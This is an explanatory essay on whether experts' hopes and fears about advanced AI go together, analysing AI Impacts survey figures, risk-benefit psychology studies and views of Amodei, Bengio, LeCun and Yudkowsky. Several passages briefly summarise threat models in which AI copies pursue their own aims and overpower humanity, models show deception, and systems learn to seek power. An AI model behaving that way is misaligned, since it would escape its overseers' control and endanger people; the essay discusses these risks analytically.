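# Do high hopes and dire concerns about AI go together in the same people, and what does that say about expert disagreement?

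## What AI researchers were asked about good and bad outcomes

AI researchers disagree about how the technology will affect humanity in the long run. Some expect a great increase in human flourishing, some fear human extinction, and many take both possibilities seriously. In January 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, announced the results of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The group wrote that few were confident optimists or confident pessimists about advanced AI, and that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together".

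Of the participants, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these people still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

The statement could mean that many people hold both expectations at once, or that the people with the highest hopes tend to have the gravest concerns. Either could be true without the other, and readers need to know how the group obtained its figures to tell which one they support.

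### The survey and its question

The figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the group collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 in six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the group found email addresses for 92% of these researchers, 20,066 in all, of which 1,607 failed. The other 18,459 addresses yielded 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. After a pilot that compared paid with unpaid invitations, the group offered every participant $50.

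The survey's response rate was 15%, so worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods addresses this concern at length. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

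This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about the overlap of hopes and concerns, which the group did not check in the same way. One known distortion affects the overlap, because women took part at about 66% of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. The sample therefore probably leans a little towards people who give weight to the extremes, but the effect must be small because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited.

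The question about outcomes concerns "high-level machine intelligence", defined in the survey as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The machines only have to be feasible, not widely adopted. The definition excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and rate their overall long-run impact on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", for which the survey gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example, and the worst was "extremely bad", for which its example was human extinction.

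Because respondents assume that the machines will exist, a researcher who thinks they are centuries away answers on the same basis as one who expects them by 2030. Doubts about whether the technology will arrive should therefore not affect the answers, although doubts about how much it would change the world may.

The five outcomes are also mutually exclusive, because each describes AI's overall impact. A researcher who expects AI to cure many diseases and also put many people out of work expects a single mixed future, and she would place it wherever she thinks the balance falls, perhaps under "on balance good". If she gives 20% to each of the two extremes, she means that either of two very different futures could happen. Overlap in this survey therefore reflects uncertainty about one result, not a belief that AI will have both good and bad effects.

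Finally, each respondent's answers must total 100%, so giving more to one outcome leaves less for the others. This makes it harder to combine very high hopes with very grave concerns, but respondents can still do so by giving less to the three middle outcomes.

### The 2023 results

The question drew 2,704 answers, with these means and medians:

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
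| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, so the medians together don't represent any one respondent's answers. For the extremely good outcome, the mean is more than twice the median because a minority with very high hopes pulls the mean up.

Averages cannot show whether the same people hold both hopes and concerns. The means of 23% for flourishing and 9% for extinction could arise even if no researcher gave both outcomes any chance, for example if 23% were certain of flourishing, another 9% were certain of extinction, and the rest put all their probability on outcomes in between.

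In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that 64% of respondents gave more than zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Net optimists, who gave good outcomes more total probability than bad ones, made up 68.3% of respondents, and 48.4% of them gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, who did the reverse, 58.6% gave at least 5% to the extremely good outcome. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome. The peer-reviewed version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, has the same results in rounder numbers.

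Of these figures, the 64% is the most direct evidence for the word "usually", because it counts researchers who gave some probability to both ends of the scale. But any probability above zero qualifies, and a researcher who gives human extinction a 1% chance hardly has a dire concern in the ordinary sense, though a 1% chance would be alarming if it were accurate.

The figures for optimists and pessimists use the higher threshold of 5%, but they apply it only to the extreme opposite the researcher's overall view. A net optimist can count towards the 48% because of her concern alone, even if she placed all her hope under "on balance good" and nothing under "extremely good". Likewise, a net pessimist who counts towards the 59% may expect mildly bad results and give extinction no weight. None of the three figures in the January 2024 announcement gives the share of researchers who put at least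 5% on both extremes.

"Usually" overstates the case for the optimists, since slightly more than half of them gave less than a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. They make up about 35% of all respondents. Not all of them are confident optimists, because someone can think extinction very unlikely and still give a 30% chance to results that are bad on balance. Even so, any claim that confident optimists are few has to account for a group this large.

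About 48% of net optimists gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Net optimists were 68.3% of the sample, so those who gave that outcome at least 5% make up about 33% of the sample (48.4% of 68.3%). The remaining 25% or so must come from the 32% who were not net optimists, which means about 78% of that smaller group gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%. Part of the gap between 48% and 78% comes from the sorting, because probability on the extremely bad outcome itself counts against being a net optimist. We can't tell from these percentages whether hopes and concerns are correlated without the paired answers of individual respondents.

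### The chart with one bar per respondent

The impression that high hopes and dire concerns go together comes in good part from a chart of the 2016 survey, first published in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017). Katja Grace, who leads the survey, drew a narrow column for each of 355 machine-learning researchers, divided according to the probabilities that the researcher gave to the five outcomes, and arranged the columns roughly in order of optimism. She noted that nearly four times as many researchers had not answered, and that nobody knew what their columns would have looked like.

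The 2023 papers contain the same kind of chart for a random 800 of the respondents. Each bar shows one person's whole answer, so a bar containing both end bands means that person gave weight to both extremes. The chart shows that this is common. Grace and colleagues concluded from it that respondents' views are too complex for a single axis from optimism to pessimism.

However, the chart is a poor guide to whether people with higher hopes also have greater concerns. It sorts the bars by a weighted sum of each person's probabilities, so bars with a large "extremely good" band tend towards one end and bars with a large "extremely bad" band towards the other. A viewer will see something like a trade-off between hope and concern even if the two are unrelated across people.

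Grace and colleagues report that the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds. But the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These comparisons support only weak conclusions, because the respondents were not the same in each round and a median at a round number like 5% can stay there while many individual answers change.

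AI Impacts has published the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace (2025) had described them as coming soon in the *FAQ* of 31 October. The statement that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together predates that publication and is based on the 2023 survey, which had a larger sample. Even if the 2024 results show that the pattern has not lasted, the 2023 answers are still evidence that it held then.

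### Co-occurrence and correlation

High hopes and dire concerns about AI can be "found together" in two senses. They co-occur in a person who gives real weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The threshold for real weight is a matter of choice, and the survey papers use more than zero in one place and at least 5% in others. Across a group, the correlation between the two is positive if people who give more weight to one extreme also tend to give more to the other, and negative if they tend to give less.

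The table uses four invented respondents to illustrate the difference. Each has one probability for the extremely good outcome and two alternative probabilities for the extremely bad one. The remaining probability goes to the three middle outcomes.

| Respondent | Extremely good | Extremely bad, version 1 | Extremely bad, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Boris | 30% | 10% | 15% |
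| Carla | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Daniel | 10% | 20% | 5% |

In both versions, all four people give at least 5% to each extreme, so co-occurrence is complete. The averages are also the same, at 25% for extremely good outcomes and 12.5% for extremely bad ones. But the correlation is as negative as possible in version 1, where the most hopeful person is the least concerned, and as positive as possible in version 2, where the most hopeful person is also the most concerned. Knowing only that all four people gave weight to both extremes is therefore not enough to tell which version is true.

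In version 2, everyone considers a good extreme twice as likely as a bad one, but they disagree about magnitude, or how likely any extreme outcome is. Anna gives the extremes a total of 60% and Daniel gives them 15%. In version 1, the totals are closer, ranging from 30% to 45%, and people disagree mainly about direction, or how the probability of an extreme outcome divides between good and bad.

Hopes and concerns can also be correlated across researchers when no researcher takes both extremes seriously. If one researcher gave each extreme a 1% chance, a second gave each 2%, a third 3% and a fourth 4%, their hopes and concerns would be perfectly correlated, but none of them would take either extreme seriously by the 5% standard.

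By these definitions, the AI Impacts figures measure co-occurrence, or something close to it. They count people who lean one way but still give some weight to the extreme outcome on the other side. They don't show that a researcher who raises her estimate of flourishing will also tend to have a higher estimate of extinction, and it would be a mistake to quote them as evidence of that.

Hope and concern can also be correlated across topics instead of across people. A survey might ask how much good and how much harm people expect from AI in medicine, warfare, schools and sport. Averaging the answers for each topic would show whether the topics that arouse the most hope also arouse the most concern, but not whether the same people feel both. If respondents expected a lot of both good and harm in medicine and very little of either in sport, the correlation across topics would be positive, even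 if the more hopeful respondents were less worried on every topic. The 2023 survey does not allow this comparison, because its 1,345 respondents rated only how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and all eleven were things to worry about, from misinformation to engineered viruses.

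## The view that hopes and concerns both follow from expecting powerful AI

Someone may have both high hopes and dire concerns about AI because she expects it to become very powerful. A system with enough biological knowledge to design a cure also has enough to help design a disease, and a system that can work unsupervised for weeks can spend that time doing something nobody wanted. People who expect such systems therefore have reason to give more weight to both flourishing and extinction, while those who think AI will remain an office tool have little reason to expect either.

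If this is right, holding both expectations is no more puzzling than thinking that a fast car will save time and may kill its driver. The view also implies that in groups whose members differ mainly in how powerful they expect AI to be, those with higher hopes should also have graver concerns. Hopes and concerns would then be correlated, rather than just occurring together in the same people.

### One set of abilities, two lists of consequences

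Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, derives both benefits and dangers from the same definition of "powerful AI". He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which repeats the definition.

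| Ability | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out and direct biological research | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Someone without training makes a biological weapon |
| Work alone on long tasks, in millions of copies | Research projects run far faster than human teams could manage | The copies pursue aims of their own and overpower humanity |
| Make economic decisions and do most jobs | At best, 20% annual growth in developing countries | Mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth |
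| Give states a military and intelligence advantage | Democracies hold off autocracies | A government or company seizes lasting power |

The biology row shows how closely the hope and the concern are connected. On the hopeful side, Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He adds that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they became possible. He infers that a shortage of talent limits the field, and that a large supply of artificial talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

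His argument for concern starts from the observation that killing on a huge scale takes both ability and motive, and one person rarely has both. People who could create a plague tend to have careers, discipline and a lot to lose. An AI that guided anyone through the work step by step would give the ability to people who have the motive.

Both arguments rest on the premise that expert skill is scarce and that AI would make it plentiful. A reader who accepts this premise has reason for both hope and concern, while one who thinks that materials, laboratory practice or luck matter more than skill should discount both arguments.

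The danger of losing control of AI also grows as it becomes more capable. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argued in 2023 that "greater intelligence over more domains increases the risks". He listed strategic reasoning, persuasion, hacking and the invention of new technologies among the skills that would make a hostile system dangerous. The same skills would be valuable in a friendly system. Amodei says developers already see deception and other strange behaviour in their models. To complete long tasks, a system must keep working towards its goal, so more capable systems will also be more persistent when they go wrong.

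Some dangers would come from the progress people hope for. Amodei worries that a century of progress squeezed into a decade could itself destabilise societies, for instance if attempts to make people more intelligent also made them less stable.

### Two forecasts that differ only about arrival

Suppose Emma and Felix agree about what powerful AI would do if anyone built it. They both give it a 40% chance of a very good result, a 10% chance of a very bad one, and a 50% chance of something in between. They also agree that AI will bring neither extreme if nobody builds the powerful kind. But Emma thinks powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving, and Felix thinks it has a 20% chance.

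Each person's overall forecast for an outcome is the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance of that outcome if it does. Emma's forecast is 36% for a very good outcome and 9% for a very bad one. Felix's is 8% and 2%. Emma is four and a half times as hopeful and as concerned as Felix, although both think a very good outcome is four times as likely as a very bad one.

In a group of people like these, hope and concern would be perfectly correlated. They can still go together when people disagree a good deal about safety. If Felix thought powerful AI had a 20% chance of a very bad result, twice Emma's figure, his overall estimate would still be only 4%. He would have to raise the 20% to 45% to be as worried as she is.

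We therefore can't infer much from Felix's calm about how safe he thinks powerful AI would be. If a new model led him to expect powerful AI, his hope and concern would both rise sharply, even though he had learned nothing about safety.

### When the question assumes arrival

Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive cannot explain the AI Impacts figures, because the survey's question assumes that it will. Emma and Felix would therefore both answer 40% and 10%.

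The argument applies to the survey only if people disagree about what happens after the machines arrive. People who agree that machines will outdo humans at every task may still disagree about how much that would change the world. Suppose Emma gives a 90% chance that such machines would transform the world, Felix gives 20%, and both use the same odds as before for how a transformation would turn out. Emma's answers would again be 36% and 9%, and Felix's would be 8% and 2%, with most of his probability on the three middle outcomes.

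People disagree about how much powerful AI would achieve. Amodei rejects both the extreme view that it would solve every problem within days and the opposite view that it would add very little because progress depends on data and social factors. The limits he lists include the speed of experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and physics. A researcher who thinks these limits are severe could accept that powerful AI will exist and still expect the world to become only moderately richer.

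Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability of a dramatic speed-up in global technology was 20% for two years after high-level machine intelligence and 80% for thirty years after. These answers leave room for disagreement about how much the machines would change, but medians don't show how far apart individuals were. Since every participant was asked about good and bad outcomes, AI Impacts could directly test the view that hopes and concerns both follow from expecting powerful AI, by checking whether those who expected a greater speed-up also gave more probability to both extremes.

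Expected arrival dates seem to have had little influence on how much probability respondents gave to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. If expecting it sooner made people give more weight to both extremes, the mean combined probability of the two should have risen, but it fell slightly. This is only a hint, because the two surveys had different respondents, but it is what we would expect if people followed the instruction to assume that the technology would arrive.

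Another difficulty for this view is that the limits on what AI can change may reduce its benefits more than its harms. For example, clinical trials delay a new cure but would not delay the release of a harmful virus. Amodei expects AI to improve health much more reliably than peace or democracy, because it can help either side in a conflict. Someone who takes these limits seriously might therefore have much lower hopes for AI but be only slightly less concerned about it.

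### People who hold both expectations

Amodei comes close to stating this view. He wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both how radical the benefits of AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He treated the risks as a reason for caution rather than gloom, since he saw them as the only obstacle to "a fundamentally positive future". Two years later he called the situation dangerous, but thought that with decisive and careful action "our odds are good". In the survey's terms, he is a net optimist with serious concerns.

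Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and such a company can benefit when people believe AI is enormously powerful, whether for good or ill. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made this complaint about AI executives in general while attacking Amodei's forecasts of job losses. Other company leaders have spoken of extreme danger while building the technology. Tegmark, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in January 2023 that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". In May of that year, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a public statement about the risk.

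Academic researchers have less to gain financially from promoting AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told the US Senate that AI's potential benefits for all of humanity motivate him, according to *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He has spent the past decade studying how people can keep power over machines that will eventually be more powerful than they are.

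Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, expressed both hope and concern in his *Banquet speech* (2024). He said AI would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if everyone shared equally in the productivity gains. He also warned of an existential threat from digital beings more intelligent than humans, and said that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of them. The University of Toronto's *In his words* reports that he was convinced AI would bring great benefits in health care but only hoped for them elsewhere.

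Hinton's hopes and concerns are about somewhat different machines, however. The assistants he expects to raise productivity in almost every industry need not be more intelligent than people, while the beings he fears are. If much of the good can come from moderately capable AI but the worst harm requires very powerful AI, a person who starts to expect powerful AI will raise her concern more than her hope.

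Bengio's change of mind, which he described in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), is the nearest thing to an experiment on the arrival argument. For years he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He had read Russell's arguments about losing control and understood them intellectually, but they seemed to concern a distant future, and he expected society to reap large benefits well before then. In the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and his concern grew through the winter and spring.

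Bengio's concern rose as predicted, but he reports no matching rise in hope. He already knew the case for danger, and it began to weigh on him once he expected human-level AI soon. Much of his earlier hope had rested on ordinary AI in medicine, climate research and other fields, and expecting human-level AI sooner did not increase that hope. A shorter wait also left less time to learn how to control such systems, which makes a bad result more likely if they arrive. The example of Emma and Felix leaves out this effect because it holds the odds of a bad result fixed.

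Bengio remained hopeful about AI. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he accepted that humanity had a good chance of benefiting immensely if it worked out how to control AI and how to stop companies, governments and individuals from abusing it. Otherwise, he thought, even a medical breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth risking everyone's life.

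His outlook changed again when he thought he had found a solution to the first problem. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" over the previous year, which he credited to his research on "Scientist AI", a design meant to make honest predictions without having goals of its own. He also said that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially and that their growing autonomy worried him. Critics doubt that the design will be ready in time, as 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed him in April 2026. Whether or not they are right, his case shows that a new belief about control can raise someone's hopes and lower their concerns even when they expect AI to be as capable as before.

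### Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio and Hinton. Bengio (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that recent advances had led all three to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the three, only Bengio and Hinton became alarmed.

Part of LeCun's calm fits the argument from capability. He expects comparatively little from the language models behind today's chatbots, so he need not fear that they will take over the world. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he recommends other designs and says that simply enlarging language models will never produce human-level AI.

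But he thinks those other designs could reach human level within 5 to 10 years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That is at least as soon as Bengio estimated in 2023. The Decoder reports that he expects AI to become smarter than people and to serve them as a collaborator. He denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and he expects engineers to build guardrails into the machines' objectives and make them about as safe as airliners.

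LeCun therefore expects AI to become very capable, and he has high hopes for it without the dire concerns. His position is coherent even if he is wrong about the guardrails. Capability leads to danger only if control is difficult or misuse is hard to prevent, and he denies that control is difficult. His case doesn't refute a claim about what people tend to think, since a tendency allows exceptions. We can't tell from the published figures how common such exceptions are, because the net optimists with little fear of extinction may include people who expected only mild benefits.

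Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic than Amodei. He expects superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. But he also thinks an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursued what is good for people, could make an immensely valuable future possible.

Amodei describes the usual argument for expecting disaster by default. In this argument, developers train a model to achieve many different goals, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general and keeps doing so in the real world, at humanity's expense. Amodei replies that supporters mistake a loose argument about incentives for proof. He says it assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas in his experience models pick up a jumble of humanlike characters from their training text.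 He still considers misalignment a real risk, but not inevitable or even probable.

Yudkowsky and Amodei agree that AI will be extremely powerful, and they agree about how much is at stake. Yudkowsky's hopes are as high as anyone's about how good the best outcome would be, but the survey asked how likely that outcome is. Someone with his views would put most of the 100% on "extremely bad" and have little left for "extremely good", however wonderful they thought the good outcome would be.

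Greta and Hugo, invented forecasters like Emma and Felix, show how such differences affect the numbers. Greta trusts engineers to make powerful AI safe, and Hugo expects it to go wrong by default.

| Forecaster | Arrival | Very good, if it arrives | Very bad, if it arrives | Very good overall | Very bad overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 90% | 40% | 10% | 36% | 9% |
| Felix | 20% | 40% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
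| Greta | 90% | 60% | 1% | 54% | 0.9% |
| Hugo | 90% | 5% | 80% | 4.5% | 72% |

Emma is both more hopeful and more concerned than Felix, who does not expect powerful AI. Among Emma, Greta and Hugo, who all expect powerful AI, the most hopeful is the least concerned. The argument from capability should therefore hold best in a group where some people expect AI to transform the world and others expect very little of it. Among people who agree that AI will transform the world, most of the remaining disagreement is about control and misuse, so higher hopes will tend to go with lower concerns.

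## The view that people lean towards hope or towards concern

Greta and Hugo, the invented forecasters who both expect powerful AI, differ in their hopes and concerns because they disagree about whether engineers can control it. But people may also lean towards hope or concern without having any view about engineering. Someone who likes AI may think it is both useful and safe, while someone who dislikes it may see a lot of danger and little good. If most people lean this way, those with the highest hopes should have the mildest concerns.

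This prediction conflicts with the view that expecting powerful AI raises both hope and concern. It is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that many researchers give some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, since people can lean one way and still take both seriously unless the lean is very strong.

### One feeling behind two judgements

*A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) examined how people judge the risks and benefits of activities and technologies. People tended to see less benefit in the ones they judged riskier. This inverse relation held on two different measures, and it depended on a person's overall opinion of the activity or technology. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people mix up risk and benefit.

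Risk and benefit often rise together in the world. Major surgery and strong medicines are dangerous, and people accept them because they do a lot of good. A dangerous and useless product usually fails to sell, or a government bans it. Among the things that remain in use, the riskier ones should therefore tend to be more beneficial. People who see the opposite are probably not judging risk and benefit separately.

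Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that judgements of risk and benefit come from a single feeling. Psychologists use "affect" for the sense that something is good or bad, and "heuristic" for a mental shortcut. A person who uses the affect heuristic to judge the risk and benefit of nuclear power consults her general feeling about it for both. If the feeling is favourable, she will report low risk and high benefit.

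In the first of two experiments, Finucane and colleagues had participants judge risks and benefits under time pressure, which gave them less time to analyze and made them rely more on feeling. The inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit grew stronger, whereas it should have weakened if it came from careful reasoning.

In the second experiment, participants read about only one side of a technology, for example that its benefits were high, and then judged both its risks and its benefits. The researchers predicted that good news about benefits would make the technology seem safer, and that bad news about risks would make it seem less useful. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami, 2009), the public record of the data, reports that the results confirmed this.

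The second experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers decided what each participant read. Some of the effect could still come from reasonable inference. A person who learns that a power station is very useful may conclude that competent people built it, and that it is therefore likely to be safe. This explanation fits the first experiment less well, since people in a hurry have less time to make such inferences.

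A general feeling can also reflect knowledge. The review *Affect Risk and Decision Making* argues that people are unlikely to use analysis rationally without some guidance from feeling, and that individuals differ in how much they rely on feeling. An engineer's unease about a system may come from years of watching similar systems fail. But if her low hopes and grave concerns both stem from that unease, they are one piece of evidence about the system, not two.

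### Experts and the public rate 71 scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, looked for the same pattern in opinions about AI. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant saw 15 statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71, and rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

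The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which zero is the midpoint. The averages for six of the scenarios show how the ratings varied:

| In ten years, AI... | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Public: risk | Public: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | −19 | 61 | 5 | 31 |
| is misused by criminals | 78 | −62 | 68 | −27 |
| destroys humanity | 31 | −76 | 42 | −29 |
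| is humorous | −60 | −1 | −23 | −7 |
| can optimise itself | 30 | 58 | 43 | 12 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 55 | 46 | 6 |

Brauner and colleagues correlated risk with benefit across people, using each participant's average ratings, and across scenarios, using each statement's average ratings. A correlation coefficient ranges from −1 (a perfect inverse relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect direct relation).

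| Group | Compared across | Correlation of risk and benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 119 people | −0.295 | −0.45 to −0.12 |
| Public | 1,100 people | −0.639 | −0.67 to −0.60 |
| Experts | 71 scenarios | −0.534 | −0.68 to −0.34 |
| Public | 71 scenarios | −0.524 | −0.67 to −0.33 |

These figures are easy to confuse, partly because the paper's caption describes the first two as correlations across the 71 topics. But the accompanying text treats them as differences between individuals, and the confidence intervals are as wide as one would expect for 119 and 1,100 observations. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had already reported both of the public's coefficients, but it analyses the same 1,100 people, so it does not independently confirm the result.

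Only the correlations across people are evidence of whether the most hopeful people are the least concerned. The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one rating that goes along with the other, is about 41% for the public but only 9% for the experts. So you can predict very little about how much risk an expert sees in AI from how much benefit she sees.

Two much smaller groups showed the same inverse relation across people. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues recruited 60 participants from China and 52 from Germany through personal networks. The correlation was −0.496 in the Chinese group and −0.342 in the German group, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

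### How much of the inverse relation is a lean?

The correlations across people can partly reflect which scenarios each participant happened to receive. Suppose Ines and Jonas agree about every scenario, but Ines draws more of the grim ones. On average, she will rate risk higher and benefit lower than he does, even though neither leans more towards concern.

If everyone in a group rated every scenario the same way, random differences in which scenarios each person saw would produce a correlation across people of roughly −0.5, about the same as the correlation across scenarios. These differences could therefore explain some or all of the experts' −0.295, but they cannot fully explain the public's −0.639, which is stronger than the correlation across scenarios. Brauner and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could check this by measuring how far each person's ratings depart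 from the average for the scenarios that person saw.

The correlation across scenarios has a simpler explanation than feeling, which is that many of the statements describe results that are good or bad by definition. People can see that criminal misuse is risky and not very useful, or that better health is useful and not very risky, without a mental shortcut. Alhakami and Slovic instead studied activities and technologies, which can have both large benefits and large risks. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics could have created spurious correlations.

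The risk ratings also measure something different from the dire concerns in AI Impacts' survey. Experts gave the destruction of humanity a risk of 31, far below the 74 they gave to AI that "knows everything about me". They can hardly have thought that human extinction would do less harm than a loss of privacy, so they probably rated its risk lower because they thought it very unlikely (−76). A low risk rating can therefore mean either that experts think a development would be harmless or that they don't expect it to happen.

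Brauner and colleagues' data also partly support the view that expecting more from AI raises both hope and concern. Among the public, people who expected more of the scenarios to come true saw slightly more risk (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14). Experts who expected more of the scenarios to come true also saw more benefit (0.40), but the link with risk (0.14) was too weak to distinguish from zero.

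Applying the standard formula for a partial correlation to these figures gives a rough comparison of people with equal expectations. The inverse relation between risk and benefit strengthens from −0.64 to −0.69 among the public and from −0.30 to −0.39 among experts. Expectations therefore move hope and concern slightly in the same direction, while something else moves them more strongly in opposite directions. This could be a general feeling about AI, chance, or reasoned beliefs such as those that divide Greta from Hugo. Experts' beliefs about AI may cluster in this way.

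Brauner and colleagues favour a psychological explanation. They find it entirely plausible that a person could see a development as both highly beneficial and highly risky, but suspect that many people avoid this combination because they prefer their judgements to be consistent. On average, though, the experts rated some scenarios high on both, including AI that can optimise itself, which scored well above the midpoint for risk and benefit. Of the scenarios in the table, this is the closest to the powerful systems that AI Impacts asks about.

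The inverse relation is weaker among experts than among the public, perhaps because knowledge helps people judge risk and benefit separately, as one would expect if analysis weakens the affect heuristic. But people who strongly dislike AI seldom make a career of it, so experts probably differ less in their general feeling about it, and this narrower range would also weaken the correlation. "Expert" is also a loose description of this group. Of the 119, only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while 51 said they were well informed and 11 had basic knowledge.

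### Groups that see more benefit also see less risk

Comparisons between groups quite consistently fit the view that people lean towards hope or towards concern. The experts saw less risk than the public (averages of 19 and 35) and more benefit (15 and −5). The Chinese participants likewise saw less risk than the German participants (4 and 18) and more benefit (22 and 7).

Within the German public, older people saw more risk and less benefit in AI, while people who felt better prepared to deal with it saw less risk and more benefit. If age or confidence only made people expect AI to have larger effects, it should have moved both ratings in the same direction. These links are weak, however. Age and gender together explained about 4% of the variation in each rating.

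Such comparisons don't prove that more hopeful people within each group are less worried. Chinese participants could be more favourable than Germans on average even if, within each country, the most hopeful people were also the most worried. The correlations within each group suggest otherwise, but they are separate evidence and may be stronger or weaker.

### Questions that allow or prevent both answers

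The format of a survey question can hide people who feel strongly on both sides. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked respondents whether they were more excited about AI, more concerned about it, or equally excited and concerned. Someone who is very excited and very concerned has to choose "equally", and so does someone who feels little of either. A rise in the "more concerned" group could also mean that people have become more concerned or just less excited.

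The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both, but the totals don't show how many do. If 55% of people were excited and 55% were nervous, the share who were both could be anything from 10% to 55%. An overlap of 10% would mean that the two feelings mostly occurred in different people, about 30% would mean that they were unrelated, and 55% would mean that everyone who was excited was also nervous. Readers need a count of the people who gave both answers to tell these cases apart.

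The General Attitudes towards AI Scale, a psychological questionnaire, measures positive and negative attitudes separately. Brauner and colleagues used it in their study of Germany and China. Among the 52 Germans, people with more positive attitudes saw more benefit in the scenarios (0.45), but positive attitudes were only weakly related to perceived risk (−0.12). More negative attitudes went with greater perceived risk (0.40) and were less closely related to perceived benefit (−0.22).

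This pattern suggests that liking AI and fearing it are partly separate, since a single lean towards hope or concern would have produced correlations of similar strength for both. The evidence is weak, because the group was so small that only the first of the four correlations was statistically significant. Among the Chinese participants, neither part of the scale correlated much with either rating.

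The AI Impacts survey also allows both answers, though its fixed total of 100% creates some trade-off of its own.

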